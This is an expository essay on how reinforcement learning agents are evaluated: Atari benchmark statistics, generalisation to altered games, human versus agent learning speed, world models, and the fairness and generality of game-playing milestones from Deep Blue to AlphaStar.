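A network starts with random weights and explores partly at random, so training the same method twice produces two different agents. Researchers call each attempt a run and usually publish scores from only a few. More runs are expensive. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that five runs on more than 50 games would take over 1,000 days of computing on a graphics processor. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) estimated that a single run on the full set of games would cost about $36,000 for Rainbow and $110,000 for Agent57 at standard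 cloud prices. Of 17 algorithms with full results on a public leaderboard, only one came from a group outside Google or DeepMind, and few outsiders could therefore check the best-known scores.

Agarwal and colleagues tested how reliable scores from a few runs are by training five well-known methods on the 26 games of Atari 100k, the two-hour test, with 100 runs of each method. They then drew small sets of runs at random, treating each set as a separate experiment, and compared the medians. The medians varied so much that small experiments could easily rank the methods in the wrong order. DER, for example, may be better than OTR, although OTR's published scores are higher. Papers on this benchmark had mostly used three or five runs, but a reliable median needed 50 to 100. Even with 100 runs, two experiments on the same method could differ by 20%.

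Agarwal and colleagues also found that some researchers had reported the highest scores from training instead of the final scores. The developers of a method called CURL had done something like this, and CURL appeared to beat DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL.

Few groups can afford 100 runs, so "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" mainly recommends better reporting. The first step is to publish a range instead of a single number. A researcher repeatedly draws new sets of runs at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, recalculates the summary for each set, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The paper also recommends performance profiles, which are curves showing what share of runs exceeds each possible score. Its free software library, rliable, does these calculations.

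Agarwal and colleagues recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all the runs and averages the rest. If the agent with the five scores above had four identical runs on each game, its interquartile mean would be 108%, the average of the middle ten of its 20 scores. The interquartile mean is much steadier than the median when there are few runs, which makes it good for comparing methods. But it has a serious drawback as evidence of generality, because the lowest quarter it drops includes the games at which the agent fails. They also offer the optimality gap, which includes those failures. It is the average amount by which an agent falls short of 100%, which for this agent is 34 percentage points.

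An uncertainty range for an average score can still hide unreliable training. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) explain that this range shrinks as researchers add runs, while the differences between runs remain. They trained PPO, a common algorithm, 100 times on a simulated pendulum task, and about 30% of the runs failed. They recommend also showing the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles of runs. On five Atari games, DQN and Rainbow had similar spreads, which were large in some games.

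These results cast doubt on many of the small improvements that researchers have claimed over rival methods, but not much on the overall rise in Atari scores. Luck cannot explain the difference between DQN's median of 94% and Agent57's median of 1,975%.

### Five games that predict 57

To reduce the computation needed for testing, Aitchison and colleagues looked for the five Atari games that best predict an algorithm's median score on all 57. They tried every combination of five games on the published scores of 62 algorithms, and the best was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. A weighted combination of these scores, which they call Atari-5, usually comes within about 10% of the true median. For MuZero it gives 2,091%, against a true median of 2,041%. Name This Game alone predicts the median with a typical error of 27%. The seven games in DeepMind's first DQN paper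 do worse than that one game, with an error of 39%.

The prediction works because scores on many of the games rise and fall together. The closest pair is Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, which have very similar rules and differ mainly in their graphics. So an agent that does well on all 57 games has shown less variety than it would by doing well on 57 independent tests.

Correlations between scores are not enough on their own to show that the games all require the same skill. Scores could also move together because better methods and longer training help on almost every game, much as a student who works hard tends to get better marks in every subject.

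Atari-5 is least accurate for games in which rewards are hard to find, such as Montezuma's Revenge, and these games are often the most interesting for judging claims about generality. Skiing even goes against the general trend, since algorithms that do well at Alien tend to do worse at it. Atari-5 also predicts the median score, which can hide very poor results on the worst games. Aitchison and colleagues recommend testing the hard games separately when they matter.

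On results from a paper that was not used to build it, Atari-5 gave estimates that were 13% to 26% too low, but it swapped only one pair when ranking the four algorithms. It is therefore more useful for ranking methods than for measuring how good each one is.

### Measuring ability and generality separately

Two agents can each beat the human tester at 20 of 40 games, one by winning the 20 easiest and the other by winning half of the easy games and half of the hard ones. The second pattern suggests that the agent has specialised in certain kinds of game. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, proposed measures that tell these two agents apart.

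They used item response theory, which education researchers developed to analyse exams. It treats each game as an exam question and each AI method as a student. The chance that a method succeeds at a game, here meaning that it at least matches the human tester, is:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the method's ability and b is the game's difficulty. If θ equals b, the chance of success is 50%. The third quantity, a, is the game's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong methods from weak ones. A computer estimates all three from the table of results, so a game counts as difficult if few methods succeed at it.

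Their new measure, generality, takes the games at each level of difficulty and asks how much the method's scores vary among them:

generality = 1 ÷ (sum of the variances at each level of difficulty)

A method that wins every game up to some level and loses every game beyond it has no variance at any level, so its generality is infinite. Such a method resembles a pocket calculator that fails on very large numbers. We still consider that calculator a general tool for multiplication, but we would not say the same of one that could only multiply even numbers.

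They applied this to about 40 methods on 49 Atari games. Ability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.16, and they concluded that progress on Atari had not come from a loss of generality. If they had ignored difficulty and measured only how uneven each method's scores were, the most able methods would have looked the least general, because their scores were the most uneven.

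The result eases the worry that researchers were getting higher scores by making agents more specialised. It is not evidence that better Atari agents were becoming more general, because that would require a positive correlation. The measure also doesn't capture how far an agent's competence extends, so an agent that wins only the easiest games can have the same perfect generality as one that wins nearly all of them.

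The analysis left out eight games because they could not separate the methods. On seven of them, including Montezuma's Revenge, no method matched the tester, and on Krull every method did. In four of the remaining 41 games, weaker methods tended to do better than stronger ones. One was Tennis, where an agent can avoid losing points by never serving. The estimates also depend on which methods were included, and many were variants of DQN. The study came before MuZero and Agent57.

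### How much have shared rules repaired?

Defenders of Atari research can fairly reply that many of these faults came from how people ran and reported the tests, and that researchers have fixed several of them. Sticky actions have been part of the ALE since 2017. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes modern Atari testing as more careful than the early work, citing sticky actions, varied starting positions and better reporting. Researchers now often report the interquartile mean with 95% ranges, as Castro does. Atari-5 also lets smaller groups take part.

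Castro, who works at Google DeepMind, defends Atari on different grounds. He accepts that many researchers consider the ALE saturated, meaning that the best agents score so high that it no longer separates them well. But he argues that most of this research never aimed to build superhuman game players. He thinks Atari is still a good place to study why a method works, and that this knowledge would help researchers apply the method to practical problems.

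These fixes are incomplete, however. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), most research with sticky actions still gives the agent only the buttons that matter in each game, which makes learning easier. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases its main Atari results on ten games, with three runs per experiment. Software settings also vary. Castro found that two popular libraries end a training game when the player loses a life, while two others continue until the game is over, and that this setting alone can change DQN's results considerably.

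The same difficulties arise with newer kinds of AI. *AtariBench* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take in both images and text, on Atari games. It scores 30 seconds of play rather than a whole game, because the wording of the instructions affected how cautiously a model played, and so how long it survived and how much it scored. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out anything that takes longer to achieve.

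Shared rules mainly make comparisons between agents fairer. Returning to Bellemare and colleagues' original split between games for tuning and games for testing would be more useful for judging claims about generality. Machado and colleagues called for this in 2017, after finding that some groups chose their settings using the whole set of games and others even tuned them separately for each game.

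## Do agents that master a game understand it?

Researchers have also learned a lot from a test that is easier than playing unfamiliar games. They train an agent on one game, change that game slightly and have the agent play it without further training. A person who can play Breakout can still play it if the paddle sits a little higher on the screen. If an agent cannot, its original score reflects a narrower skill than knowing what matters in the game.

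In the Atari version of Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, trained agents had come to rely on the opponent's paddle when positioning their own, and they played worse when researchers hid the opponent or changed its behaviour. Researchers often inspect a network by mapping which parts of the screen influence its choices. For Pong, these maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they might for a good player, so they did not reveal the shortcut. Training did not discourage it either, because the ball and the opponent always moved together.

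### Breakout with the paddle moved

In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues at the company Vicarious ran an early experiment of this kind. They trained A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method of the time, on their own version of Breakout and tested it on altered layouts. In one, the paddle was a few pixels higher, in another there was a wall in the middle of the screen, and in a third a group of bricks reappeared in a new place each time the ball hit it.

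They compared A3C with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects. Each rule predicts what will follow from certain conditions, such as a reward when the ball touches a brick. The system looks for the soonest reward it might reach, then works backward through the rules to find actions that lead there. Moving the paddle or adding a wall doesn't change the rules, so the system can still use them to plan.

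With the raised paddle, A3C averaged 0.6 points and the Schema Network 41.4, slightly more than its 36.3 on the standard layout. The Schema Network received a list of objects instead of an image. When Kansky and colleagues gave A3C similar information, its score rose to 11.1, so access to object positions accounted for only part of the difference. With the wall, A3C scored less than 10 points with or without this information, while the Schema Network scored 35.2.

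Another experiment tested whether the systems had learned what caused the rewards. During training, bricks of six colours earned a point, while bricks of two other colours cost a point and appeared in random positions. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the good side and averaged 5.8 points. A3C showed no preference and averaged −3.8 from images alone and 1.6 with the object information.

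These results are good evidence that learned rules of cause and effect can carry over to a new layout, but weaker evidence of how badly a well-trained agent fails on one. A3C trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what DQN had on each Atari game. Kansky and colleagues also do not report A3C's score on the standard layout, so the size of its drop is unknown.

### Overfitting to one version of a game

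Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, tested agents on game modes made by the original designers rather than by researchers. Many Atari games came with these extra modes, which change the speed, the graphics or what the player can see. The team trained DQN on the default mode of four games for 50 million frames, then tested it on nine other modes. For comparison, they trained new agents from scratch on each of those modes. They also tried a remedy, shown in the last column of this table, that combines more careful training on the default mode with 50 million further frames on the new one.

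| Game and change | Trained on default mode only | Trained on new mode only | Remedy: careful training, then practice on new mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 | 32.2 |
| Freeway: heavier, faster traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 | 25.4 |
| Hero: play starts at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 | 4,105 |
| Breakout: bricks hidden until hit | 43.4 | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| Space Invaders: shields move | 259 | 754 | 1,034 |

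In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Going up while avoiding the cars works in every mode, so an agent that had learned this should have coped when cars sometimes changed speed. DQN scored 31.4 in the default mode, about half that when cars changed speed, and almost nothing in heavier traffic. In Hero, the agent could reach level 3 and sometimes level 4 from the usual start, but it did very badly when it started at level 5, which adds few new mechanics. Farebrother and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent might be memorising routes.

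They also tested each agent on the other modes every 500,000 frames during its training on the default mode. In Freeway, the agent's scores on the heavier-traffic modes rose at first, as it learned things that were useful in any version of the game, then fell as it kept adjusting to the default mode. This is overfitting, in which a system fits its training material so closely that it gets worse at anything slightly different. The pattern was clear only in Freeway. But developers who test only on the training version can't see overfitting, and they have every reason to keep training.

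The remedy in the table starts with regularisation, which covers several methods of discouraging a network from fitting details too closely. Farebrother and colleagues used two. One adds a penalty for large weights, so training minimises

prediction error + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The other, dropout, switches off randomly chosen units in the network during training, which makes memorising harder.

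Regularisation alone raised the score in the changing-speed mode of Freeway from 15.8 to 20.6, still well below the score from training from scratch. It helped more when the network then practised on the new mode. The last column is not directly comparable with the one before it, because its agents had 100 million frames in all. Compared with agents that spent 100 million frames on the new mode alone, regularised agents that then practised on it scored far higher in heavy-traffic Freeway (25.4 to 7.5) but lower in Hero (4,105 to 5,027). So DQN learned something reusable, but it needed tens of millions more frames to use it.

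### Simpler games, lower scores

An agent's score may fall in a changed game only because the change made the game harder. Delfosse's group dealt with this by making games easier. Their software, HackAtari, alters an Atari game's memory while the game runs. In one version of Freeway, all the cars are stopped, so the chicken can walk across. A version of Kangaroo removes the monkeys and coconuts that kill the player.

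For the 2025 paper on human intelligence, the group recruited more than 120 people online, at least eight for each of 15 games. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played an altered version for 15. People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, which gained police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. The agents had trained for 200 million frames per game with sticky actions. Of those that learn directly from images, IMPALA lost the least, but its score still fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games.

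Two features of the study probably make the gap look larger. It used these 15 variants partly because most agents did badly on them, although every agent also lost ground on a broader set of about 30 variants. People could also adjust during their 15 minutes, while the agents could no longer learn. Even with its losses, IMPALA's average on the broader set stayed above that of the expert human player. The study is therefore strong evidence that the agents relied on accidental features of their training games, but it does not show that they played the altered games worse than people did.

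Delfosse and colleagues extended the test in 2026 with JAXtari, their rebuilt versions of Atari games. They trained agents on 15 games and tested them on altered versions. Scores fell in most cases, even when the change simplified the game or only swapped the pictures of the objects. They warn that some changes alter the goal or the best strategy, so a drop in score is harder to interpret.

Agents that receive a list of objects instead of an image cope better with changes of colour, but the 2025 paper found that most changes to the gameplay still badly reduced their performance. How the list describes the objects matters too. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two such agents lost 50% and 44% of their performance when the researchers shifted every object's coordinates by the same amount. They lost almost nothing when the list gave each position relative to the player,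 but then a person, rather than the agent, had worked out that only relative positions matter.

### How quickly people learn

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) predicted failures like these before most of the experiments took place. Their example was Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must then reach it before time runs out. They argued that a person who knows the game can immediately adopt a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, collecting as many fish as possible, or beating a friend by only a little, while DQN would have to train again.

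They also compared learning speeds. DQN played Frostbite for 924 hours and reached less than 10% of the professional tester's score. Improved versions later reached 83% and 96%, but one of them had reached only 19% after 116 hours. After two hours, the amount of practice the tester had, it was barely better than random play. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, then matched or beat the tester's average of 4,335 points within 20 minutes of practice.

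For *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited 127 people online who had not played their assigned game before. They chose two games at which people beat double DQN, an improved version of DQN, and two at which it beat people. The players were told only which keys they could use and had about 15 minutes to work out everything else. They did better than random play within a minute, and within a few minutes they passed the level that double DQN reached after 115 hours. In three of the four games they also reached the professional tester's level, though this comparison slightly favors the players because it uses each person's best score so far and the tester's average.

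Tsividis and colleagues also compared how quickly people and the network improved from the same score, because adults already know how to see, while the network has to learn that from scratch. People still learned orders of magnitude faster, according to the summary in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025).

More recent studies with unfamiliar games support the same conclusion. In *Language and Experience* (2025), the median participant solved nine of ten new games within ten lives, while double DQN solved no levels. But in a game that required systematically testing combinations of objects, 40% of participants solved fewer than two of the four levels.

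### What people know before they start

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much of this speed comes from prior knowledge. They built a platform game with ladders, spikes, an enemy, a key and a door. Players had to fetch the key and reach the door, but nobody told them this. The researchers then changed how the game looked while keeping its structure and shortest solution the same, and had a new group of 120 people play each version.

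| What the players saw | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| The original game | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as spikes drawn as ice cream | 6.1 minutes |
| As in the 4.7-minute version, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks everywhere, hiding which ones are objects | 7.7 minutes |
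| All of these visual cues removed | 20 minutes |

Knowing that keys open doors helped people less than two more general ideas: that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Without any of these cues, people wandered almost at random and died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 times with them. Many gave up, so the 20-minute average may understate the difficulty.

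When Tsividis and colleagues blurred the birds, fish and other animals in Frostbite so that players could not tell what they were, first-game scores did not change significantly (417 points, against 356 for the normal game). Reading the instruction manual first raised the score to 1,848. The blurring result seems to conflict with the other study, but the blurred animals were still visible as objects, and the ice floes, water and igloo remained clear. Real animals' behaviour is also a poor guide to Frostbite, where a bird can push the player around. Both studies suggest that general expectations about objects matter more than knowing what each one is.

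Dubey and colleagues then gave a simpler platform game to a reinforcement learning agent that rewards itself for finding surprising situations. People needed about 3,000 key presses to finish the game, and about 6,500 when the pictures gave no clues. The agent needed about 4 million either way, which is about 1,300 times as many as people needed with the clues and 600 times as many as they needed without them. People playing without the clues still knew how to use the arrow keys and expected things to fall, so their result doesn't measure how fast people learn without prior knowledge.

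The agent also started with some built-in help. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, which Dubey and colleagues attribute to its convolutional network. Such a network applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image, which builds in the assumption that things that look the same should be treated the same. DQN has the same kind of network and also gets help from the score. In Frostbite, the score rises with each new floe, which leads the agent step by step towards the igloo. Lake and colleagues point out that people can work out the goal without this.

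A comparison between a person's 15 minutes and an agent's 900 hours therefore reflects both how well each learns and how much each knew beforehand. Chollet later built the distinction between the two into his definition of intelligence. Prior knowledge can also be a disadvantage. Dubey and colleagues made a small game with a princess and some hidden rewards. People assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program making random moves collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

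### Systems that bring knowledge with them

If prior knowledge explains much of the human advantage, systems that have it should learn faster. Developers can build it in by hand. EMPA, the agent in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), forms a theory of how the objects in a game affect one another, explores to test it and plans with it. In *Building AIs that learn and think like people*, a critic on the Alignment Forum objected that EMPA's developers had hard-coded a great deal and tuned the agent to their own set of games, and that the approach would not be feasible for Atari.

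Large reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem before answering, get their knowledge from text instead. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them with 32 people on simple games whose rules the players had to discover, counting the steps each player needed to first win a level. On a logarithmic scale, the best model's step counts were about 11 times closer to the human ones than double DQN's were. People solved 75% of the levels they attempted, the most successful model 65%, EMPA 64% and double DQN 28%.

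The models and people played under unequal conditions. The models received each scene as text, with object positions already listed and some general hints about such games, while people saw the screen and had 60 seconds per level. The models also needed more steps than people to win a level they had already solved, mostly because the smaller models repeated their first winning route even after noting a shorter one. In early 2026, Ying and colleagues tested models on 100 games in the style of popular ones, which the models had to play from the screen. In most games where the models made any progress, they scored 10–30% of the human median and took 12 to 18 times as long. General knowledge seems to help a model discover a game's rules much more than it helps the model play from a moving picture.

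### Training on many games

The usual reply to the altered-game experiments is that training didn't require the agents to learn anything general. An agent that sees only one version of Pong can rely on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. If training varied the opponent, that shortcut would stop working and the agent would have to track the ball. Researchers can now use JAXtari to vary rules and graphics at random during training with little compute. Delfosse and colleagues propose this as a remedy but don't report that it works.

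Software that generates new levels also lets researchers test agents on levels they have not seen. Luo and colleagues note that succeeding on new levels is still easier than playing a different game, where the goals and what the buttons do may also change. One method they describe trained a single network on 41 Atari games, then trained it further on five others. In another case, reinforcement learning raised a model's success on two held-out side quests from 34% and 48% to 80% and 84%, but the quests came from a game already familiar to the model.

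Some recent systems have trained on far more games. *NitroGen* (2026) trained a model on 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. Its success rate on games absent from its training was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of a model trained from scratch, a gain that would raise a 40% success rate to about 61%. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports a model that came close to or beat human players on most of a set of browser games it had not trained on, though its score for each game was the best of at least five attempts.

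*Gym-V* (2026) describes models trained on one group of visual puzzles and tested on others. Training on a broad group transferred well, but training on a narrow one could make a model worse at the others, because it learned a default strategy that was wrong for them. Transfer between multi-turn games was even weaker, and training on one could lower the score on another.

Training on a single game is also still the most reliable way to score highly in it. *AtariBench* compares general vision-language models with agents trained separately on each of 16 Atari games, and the specialised agents came first in 14. The tests did not use sticky actions, so the games were more predictable, which may have favoured agents that had practised them at length. The results suggest that varied training improves transfer, but that people gain much more from having played a few other games.

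### Fast learners with poor models

The other reply is that agents that practise inside a learned world model now need only about two hours of real play, as the Atari 100k results show. If they learn this quickly by working out how the game behaves, their learning would look much more like human learning.

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* directly tests whether agents that play Pong well have accurate models of the game. The researchers rebuilt five such agents and froze each one's world model. They then trained a new player entirely inside each frozen model and tested it in the real game. If the model had captured Pong accurately, the new player should have done about as well as the original agent. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. Simulus scored 20.8, but the player trained inside its model scored −11.6. For STORM, the score fell from 18.7 to −21. Across the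 26 games of Atari 100k, the new players did worse than the originals in at least 22 games for each of the four agents tested. When the researchers watched the frozen models run, balls vanished or changed direction for no reason.

They suggest that the world model may mainly give the agent extra practice close to what it is already doing, and that constant correction from the real game hides the model's faults. Their evidence supports this only partly, since two of the five agents clearly got worse when they stopped updating the models partway through training. They trained each agent only once. Even so, their results make it hard to treat fast learning on Atari as proof that an agent knows how the game works. Learning speed also depends on the kind of game. In the study by Botos and colleagues, EfficientZeroV2, a later version of the agent that did well on Atari 100k, needed far more steps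 than people did to discover the rules of new games.

Some agents recover from changes to a game if they can keep learning. In *AXIOM* (2025), researchers changed the colours or shapes of the objects halfway through a training run of 10,000 steps. AXIOM, which represents a game as a set of objects, coped well with new shapes. New colours often lowered its score, apparently because it treated the recoloured objects as new ones, but it recovered quickly once it had matched them to the behaviour it already knew. Dreamer, a world-model agent, also recovered from the colour changes. This is a fairer comparison with the people in the HackAtari study, who could also adjust as they played, but the changes affected only how the game looked, not its rules.

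## Did victories in chess, Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft lead to more general AI?

While Atari researchers tried to cover many games with one method, other teams spent years trying to beat the best people at a single difficult game. Over 200 million people watched DeepMind's Go match in 2016. Developers often presented such wins as steps towards general AI. There is little evidence that any of the winning systems was general, but much better evidence that some of the methods used to build them could be applied more widely.

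### How the systems won

Deep Blue relied on looking ahead very fast. It used 480 chips that IBM had designed only for chess, and in the longer searches of the 1997 match it examined 126 million positions a second on average. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) explains that the chips judged each position on about 8,000 features, such as king safety and trapped pieces. After Garry Kasparov won the first match 4–2 in 1996, the team spent most of the following year improving these judgements, partly to fix specific problems from those games, and won the rematch 3.5–2.5 under standard tournament conditions. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a review of how people had described such victories, found that Deep Blue's developers avoided speculating about the future of AI in their paper, while one magazine imagined machines with consciousness and free will.

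AlphaGo learned to judge positions instead of following rules that experts had written. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) writes that it first learned plausible moves from games between human experts, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training reinforced the strategies that won. During a match it searched only the most promising moves. Before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, Hassabis wrote in the January 2016 Google blog post *AlphaGo* that its most significant feature was its use of general machine learning techniques. After AlphaGo won 4–1, DeepMind's post *What we learned in Seoul with AlphaGo* still described a machine that could flexibly do the full range of human intellectual tasks as "a long way" off.

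AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, needed no human games. It started with random weights and the rules, and learned by self-play, which means playing against itself. For any position, its neural network outputs a probability for each move, p, and a predicted result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Training repeats three steps:

1. The program explores possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search, guided by p and v. The search produces improved move probabilities, π.
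2. It picks moves for both sides using π until the game ends with a result, z.
3. It adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this quantity:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² measures the error in the predicted result. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and the update raises the prediction for similar positions. The middle term moves the network's move probabilities closer to those from the search, and the last term discourages large weights. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's immediate guesses. The network learns to guess what the search would have found, and the next search starts from better guesses.

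In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) tested AlphaZero against other programs rather than people. With one minute per move for each side, it won 28 of 100 chess games against Stockfish, a champion program, and drew the rest. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported a longer match, with three hours per side and Stockfish running on hardware like that of the computer chess championship. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. The researchers called its mastery of three games an important step towards flexible AI, but acknowledged that AI systems often failed at even slightly modified tasks.

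OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight over a map that each side sees only in part. A game takes about 45 minutes and 20,000 decisions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues describe in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) how they trained one large network with PPO and used a copy of it for each of the team's five characters, or heroes. The network played 80% of its training games against itself and 20% against older versions, so that it would not forget how to beat them. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and human-written scripts decided which items to buy. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Irpan noted in *OpenAI Finals* (2019) that one ranking put OG only 11th at the time, though he did not think this mattered.

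OpenAI (2018) hoped that systems able to solve complex video games would be "highly general, with applications outside of games". It said it would ultimately judge its Dota system by how well it applied to real-world tasks.

DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players in January 2019, but that version played on a single map and as only one of the game's three factions, according to TechTalks' *DeepMind AlphaStar* (2019). It could also see every visible part of the map at once, while people must move a camera around. In October, DeepMind presented a version that played the full game through a camera view, with a limit of 22 actions every five seconds.

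AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players, which alone put it above 84% of them. It then trained in a "league" of agents. In simple self-play, an agent can cycle through strategies, like learning paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. In the league, some agents tried to beat everyone while others searched for weaknesses in those agents. After 44 days, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, although Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* pointed out that it still could not beat the very best. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) called the results strong evidence that general-purpose learning methods can work in complex situations with several participants.

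### Were the matches fair?

Canaan and colleagues propose seven dimensions for comparing a machine's conditions with a person's. Input is what each player can perceive, and output is how each can act. Experience is practice, while knowledge is information that others have compiled, such as a book of chess openings. The others are computing power, psychology and common sense. AlphaZero's published matches were against programs, so this comparison covers the other four systems:

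| Dimension | Deep Blue and AlphaGo | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar, October 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Whole board visible to both sides | All available data at once; people must click to see some of it | Camera view, but a list of units instead of a picture |
| Output | A person moved the pieces | Direct commands; reacted in 217 milliseconds on average | Direct commands, with a limit on their rate |
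| Experience | AlphaGo: hundreds of thousands of games against itself | 45,000 years of play | Imitation of human games, then 44 days in the league |
| Knowledge | Deep Blue: grandmaster games; AlphaGo: expert games | Item choices written by people | Strategies from human games |
| Computing power | Deep Blue: 480 chess chips | Up to 1,536 graphics processors for training | 32 specialised processors per agent for training |
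| Psychology | No nerves or fatigue | No nerves or fatigue | No nerves or fatigue |
| Common sense | Little use in the game | Favours people | Favours people |

In chess and Go, input and output hardly matter, because a robot arm would not have made AlphaGo a better Go player. Complaints about Kasparov's 1997 chess match against Deep Blue concerned knowledge and psychology. Kasparov said the IBM team should have let him study Deep Blue's earlier games, and that a machine has no fear and needs no rest. The team had prepared openings for him, but none of them came up in the match.

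Most of the argument about Dota 2 concerned the system's input and output. An article in Motherboard called OpenAI's advantages "basically cheating". Berner and colleagues accepted that their system received all its information at once, but they did not think this biased the comparison much. Its average reaction time was close to the 250 milliseconds they gave as typical for people, but it could still have reacted much faster at times. In 2018 Mike Cook observed that an earlier version interrupted spells and coordinated attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people, even though its reaction time was supposed to be comparable to theirs.

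Developers can test for some of these advantages, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar. After AlphaStar's private wins, DeepMind made it control the camera, and it lost its next match, played live in January 2019, to one of the professionals it had beaten. A single match with a changed agent is weak evidence that the earlier version's wider view had decided its games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues later tested the action limit more carefully in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* by training agents under different limits. Tighter limits weakened AlphaStar significantly, but looser ones weakened it too, so its strength did not come simply from acting faster than people. Under looser limits, the agent may have spent more effort on fine control of its units and less on learning varied strategies.

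Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair match would require a machine essentially equivalent to a human. They argue that a person facing a program that searches ahead could reasonably ask for notes and spare boards to try out moves on. Taken far enough, this would let the person use the same program, and the match would be between two copies of it. If organisers instead banned every technique that seemed unfair, critics could describe anything a computer does as mere calculation, and no machine could ever count as having mastered a game.

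Canaan and colleagues are right that no match can be equal in all seven respects. But an unequal match can still be informative, because which differences matter depends on the claim. In contests between people, we treat differences in knowledge, calculation and calm as part of skill, so Deep Blue's search speed is no objection to the claim that it could beat Kasparov at chess. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of practice matters mainly to claims about how efficiently it learned. Canaan and colleagues also argue that nobody can infer human-level intelligence from success in a single game. This argument is stronger because it applies even to a perfectly fair match.

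### The trained players stayed in their games

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's creators, said in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) that "Deep Blue only plays chess" and that even a small change to the rules would have forced the team to start over. A strong human Go player could also play on a board of a different size, but the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that AlphaZero could not handle variations of its games without further training.

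Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each of chess, shogi and Go. Plaat notes that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well. AlphaStar also consisted of three networks, one for each race in StarCraft II.

OpenAI Five was limited even within Dota 2. OpenAI (2019) reported that the team spent several weeks training it with a larger set of up to 25 heroes, but it reached only about the 95th percentile of players, well short of professional level. In a 2018 exhibition, it won the first two games, then lost one in which OpenAI let the audience choose deliberately bad heroes for it. Bad heroes would hurt a human team as well, so this loss is only modest evidence that its skill was narrow.

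A better test came after the match against OG, when OpenAI let the public play the system for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or about 99% without the 3,140 abandoned games that Berner and colleagues counted as wins. Only 29 teams beat it, but one of them won ten games in a row, which suggests that they had found a weakness they could use repeatedly. Superhuman Go programs also later lost to opponents who played in unusual ways. AlphaStar played anonymously, so opponents could not study it over many games, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not directly measure how well it would hold up against opponents who could.

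OpenAI Five showed some useful flexibility, all of it within Dota 2. It had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, yet it could play alongside people without further training, which surprised OpenAI. The team could also transfer the trained network to new versions of the game and continue from there, instead of starting again every few weeks.

### What the methods carried over

AlphaZero is good evidence that a method can be general even when each trained player can play only one game. AlphaGo Zero had used tricks that suit Go, such as rotating the board to get extra training examples. AlphaZero dropped these and used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, apart from the amount of random exploration, which depended on the number of legal moves. MuZero later extended the method to Atari games. Hassabis writes that AlphaZero could master any two-player game in which both sides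 see everything, but DeepMind's 2018 post said only "potentially any".

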